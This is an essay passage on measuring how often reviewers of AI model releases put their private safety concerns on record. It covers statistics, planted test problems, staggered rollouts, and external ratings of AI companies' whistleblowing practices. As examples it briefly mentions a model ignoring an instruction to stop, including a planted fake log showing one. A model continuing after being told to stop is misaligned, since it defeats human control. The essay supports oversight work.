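To tell whether reviewers kept quiet about a problem or didn't notice it, the company needs to know what they privately thought at the time. It could estimate the voice rate, the share of private concerns that reviewers put on record before the decision, in four steps.

1. Before the meeting, each reviewer lists her concerns and sends the list to a custodian who does not report to the company's managers, such as a member of an outside evaluation group.
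2. When the meeting ends, each reviewer crosses out any concern that the discussion has settled.
3. Two people independently compare the remaining concerns with the official record. They follow a written rule about what counts as a match, so that "minor fault in test software" doesn't count as a record of "the model ignored an instruction to stop".
4. The custodian passes every serious unrecorded concern to the decision-maker before the release, without the reviewer's name if possible.

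The second step prevents the company from counting a change of mind as silence. If reviewers list 24 concerns, record 9 and learn during the discussion that another 5 were unfounded, the voice rate is 9 out of 19, or 47%. Without the second step, it would be 9 out of 24, or 37.5%. Without the fourth step, the custodian might know about a danger and let the launch go ahead to keep the data clean.

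Now suppose that reviewers held 24 unsettled concerns over a year of releases and recorded 9 of them, a voice rate of 37.5%. The company then starts to require a graded form from everyone. The next year, reviewers again hold 24 concerns and record 15, so the rate rises to 62.5%. The usual test for a difference between two proportions gives

z = (0.625 − 0.375) ÷ √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/24 + 1/24)) ≈ 1.7,

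and a p-value of about 0.08. If the form made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 8% of the time. The data are compatible with anything from a slight fall in the voice rate to a rise of about 52 percentage points.

One company may have too few releases in a year to show whether the form raises the voice rate. Even if the form raises it from 37.5% to 62.5%, comparing 24 concerns from before the change with 24 from after has only about a 40% chance of producing a statistically significant result (p below 0.05). An 80% chance would require about 62 concerns from each period, or roughly two and a half years of data before the change and the same after.

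The calculation also treats each concern as independent, but concerns about the same release are likely to be raised or withheld together. If the chair is impatient, for example, several people may keep quiet. Suppose the 24 concerns come from six releases with four concerns each, and the correlation between concerns about the same release is 0.3. The variance is then 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 times as large, z falls to about 1.3, and p rises to about 0.2.

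A company with these results should probably still keep the form, because it takes little effort and the voice rate seems to have risen. But the company shouldn't tell regulators that it has proved the form works.

### When the private list changes behaviour

A reviewer who has just written down a concern may find it harder to keep quiet about it at the meeting an hour later. Or she may feel that telling the custodian was enough, and say nothing at the meeting. Either way, the private list changes the voice rate.

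In a discussion of outside reviews of AI companies, Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. They note that staff may tell an outside reviewer things they haven't told senior managers, but warn that employees may censor themselves. Similarly, release reviewers who don't trust the custodian will leave concerns off the private list.

Fear could raise the voice rate, the share of privately listed concerns that reviewers also put on record. Suppose a harsh new manager frightens the reviewers, who then list 10 concerns privately instead of 24 and record 5 instead of 9. The rate rises from 37.5% to 50%, although fewer concerns reach the people deciding on the release. A company should publish both counts alongside the rate and treat a sudden drop in private concerns as a warning.

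It could also measure the effect of the private list itself by having reviewers fill it in for only a random half of releases. If the list has no influence, the two halves should have similar numbers of official objections. This would take many releases, for the same reason as before.

A bonus tied to the voice rate would do more damage than the list. Reviewers could raise the rate by listing and recording a dozen trivial worries while hiding a serious one. The custodian should therefore report a separate voice rate for concerns that a reviewer thought serious enough to delay the release.

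### Planted problems

A company can test whether reviewers raise concerns, without asking what they privately think, by planting a problem and checking whether they report it. Airport security already uses tests like this. Software on many X-ray machines adds the image of a weapon to a scan of an ordinary bag, then tells the screener that it was a test. Undercover testers also try to carry forbidden items through checkpoints. In 2015, ABC News reported that US screeners had missed such items in 67 of 70 tests, a failure rate that could not have been learned from the number of weapons they confiscated.

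In a release review, a small team that doesn't work on the launch might add a fake log to the evidence, showing the model continuing after being told to stop. The team would reveal the fake as soon as the reviewers had given their positions, well before the release decision. Suppose the company plants 20 such problems in a year, and reviewers mention 12 on their private lists and put 6 on the official record. They have noticed 60% of the problems and spoken up about half of those. If the company knew only that 6 of 20 had reached the record, it might spend its whole budget on encouraging people to speak, when it also needs them to read the logs more carefully.

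Planted problems might also keep reviewers alert. In a 2005 laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed about 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did. Serious faults in a release are presumably rare, so reviewers may get worse at spotting them.

Planting false problems to test reviewers has two weaknesses. A reviewer who knows about the practice may dismiss a real problem as a test, which would be worse than having no tests. The rules should therefore require reviewers to report anything odd, even if they suspect it was planted. A planted problem is also easier to mention than a real one, because nobody's work is at fault and no launch will be delayed. The tests probably measure attention better than courage, so the voice rate for planted problems is likely to overstate how often reviewers raise real ones.

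The company can test its reporting channel in much the same way. In its guidance on corporate compliance, the US Justice Department asks prosecutors to consider whether a company tests its hotline, for example by following a report from start to finish. An outsider could send a harmless invented concern, then check how soon somebody replied, whether the concern reached someone who understood it, and whether anyone tried to identify the sender. One lost report reveals a fault, but a few successful tests are only weak evidence that the channel is reliable. If 30% of reports were lost, five test reports would still all arrive about one time in six.

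### Answers, overrides and hindsight

Some useful figures need no private list and no deception, though all of them can mislead.

The time it takes to answer an objection shows whether it can affect the release. The company should count how many objections received a substantive reply before the decision. An average response time leaves out objections that nobody answered, and it improves when a launch manager replies only "noted" within five minutes.

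The share of objections overridden is harder to interpret. Suppose reviewers record 9 objections in one year and managers override 3 of them, or 33%. After the company makes objecting easier, reviewers record 15, including several weaker ones, and managers override 8, or 53%. Managers might look less receptive even though they acted on 7 objections instead of 6. Similarly, a company may have no overrides because its managers are excellent or because its reviewers object only when they are certain to win.

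When a released model causes an incident, investigators can ask whether anyone foresaw it. If the concern is on the official record, the company overrode it or failed to deal with it. If it is only on a private list, somebody stayed silent. If it is on neither, either nobody noticed the problem or the person who did was unwilling to write it down even privately. This comes closer than any other measure to what the company wants to know, but serious incidents are rare, and vague worries look like predictions in hindsight. If reviewers had worried about "unexpected behaviour" before 6 of 10 releases that led to incidents, but also before 30 of 60 that caused no trouble, the worry would be weak evidence that they foresaw the incidents.

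### Introducing a rule team by team

Another weakness of comparing one year with the next is that the rule is seldom the only thing that changes. A company may adopt a new form just after an embarrassing incident, when everybody is already more alert. A better year is also likely to follow an unusually bad one, whatever the company does.

A company with several review panels could introduce the form in one panel at a time, in random order, and compare the panels that have it with those still waiting. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge design. Suppose all the panels start with a voice rate of 40%. Six months later, the rate is 65% in panels with the form and 55% in panels without it. A before-and-after comparison would show a rise of 25 percentage points in panels with the form, but the rate also rose by 15 points in the waiting panels, so the form's effect is about 10 points.

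This should be fairly easy to arrange, since companies often introduce new procedures in stages. Hospitals in California did something similar when they adopted a remote alert system one after another, though not in random order. Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that openness about mistakes is a characteristic of small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, rather than of whole hospitals. That is a good reason to compare panels within a company as well as different companies.

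Reviewers who sit on two panels would spoil the comparison by carrying new habits from one to the other. The number of panels also limits what a company can learn. Four panels can adopt a rule in 24 orders, so even a perfect pattern of results would occur by chance one time in 24, or about 4%. With three panels, that would happen one time in six.

Companies could detect changes in the voice rate sooner by pooling their data. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% would take almost 400 concerns in each period. A company with 24 concerns a year would need about 16 years to collect enough for one period, while six such companies together would need less than three. They would have to agree on what counts as a concern, but they could share totals without revealing anything about their models.

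### What outsiders can see at AI companies

The closest thing to a voice rate from an AI company may have come out by accident. METR reviewed Anthropic's 2026 staff survey on automated research, and outsiders learned from that review that four employees had changed their answers after the company contacted them. Without the review, outsiders would have known only the final result.

The European Union has come closest to asking for regular measurement. Under its code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most capable models promise to promote "a healthy risk culture", according to Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. One example it gives of a healthy culture is that anonymous surveys find staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks and know how to do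 so. Another is that staff actively use the internal reporting channels and the company acts appropriately on their reports. The company should also remind workers of its whistleblower policy every year.

These are sensible things to look for, but they don't give a voice rate. Heavy use of a channel could mean that people are candid or that there are many problems, as in Edmondson's hospitals. A survey measures how comfortable people say they are, but they may act differently at a checkpoint. Signatories commit to documenting how they carry out the code, but they commit to publishing only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where necessary. The European AI Office may therefore learn much more than the public does.

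SaferAI is one of two non-profits that rate the companies from outside. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies for SaferAI on 65 criteria. The risk governance criteria include risk culture, which covers speaking up. Anthropic had the highest governance score, 49%, and the median was 20%. Most companies could improve a good deal by copying their rivals, since a company that adopted the best published commitment on each governance criterion would have scored 75%.

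However, Stelling and colleagues scored only the companies' published safety frameworks. They point out that a company with good habits may score too low if its document is brief, and that a company may score too high if it makes detailed promises and breaks them. They also checked only whether a commitment was present, without judging its quality. Their results are evidence of what companies have promised, and those promises may be out of date. For example, Anthropic has since rewritten the May 2025 version of its policy that they assessed.

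The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses more kinds of evidence, including news reports and a questionnaire that five of the nine companies returned. It scores whistleblowing policies on 29 items, each from 0 to 10. The table gives the average for each group of items at the five highest-scoring companies. The other four averaged 0.5 or less overall.

| Company | Reporting channels | Protection | Investigations | Governance and quality checks | AI-specific provisions | Overall |
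|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 6 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The relevant column, quality checks, is nearly empty. One item is whether the company regularly measures how well its reporting system works, for example by tracking outcomes, retaliation, delays and the satisfaction of people who report. All nine companies scored zero on it, but some may measure these things privately, because the institute also gives a zero when it has no information. Anthropic's zero looks harsh because the company has promised to monitor its system, but that promise doesn't show that it has started.

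Some other scores are also debatable, so individual scores are best treated as approximate. For example, OpenAI received zero for two-way anonymous reporting, although its policy lets the compliance team reply to people who report anonymously.

The Future of Life Institute considers it good practice for a company to have at least one anonymous survey in which 70% or more of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. That threshold is low for a small panel. If six of the eight reviewers agreed, the panel would pass with 75%, even if the tester was one of the two who didn't. The institute's evidence about the companies' cultures consists mainly of dismissals, lawsuits, leaks and public statements. The institute lists no known incidents for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, but outsiders can't tell whether staff there have no concerns or are afraid to raise them.

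The institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as large companies that publish whistleblowing statistics every year, but it reports no comparable figures for the nine AI developers. California's SB 53 should lead the largest developers to compile such figures, since their directors must see internal reports every quarter, but the companies can keep the figures private.

Neither rating measures what happens at a release checkpoint, so neither can show whether a new rule made anyone more likely to object. That would take a trial, or at least a careful before-and-after comparison, inside a developer. A company may have run one without publishing it. OpenAI had a good opportunity in 2025, when it promised to let testers' impressions block a launch. It could have counted the vague doubts testers recorded in the six months before and the six months after the promise, and asked them privately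 how many they had kept to themselves.
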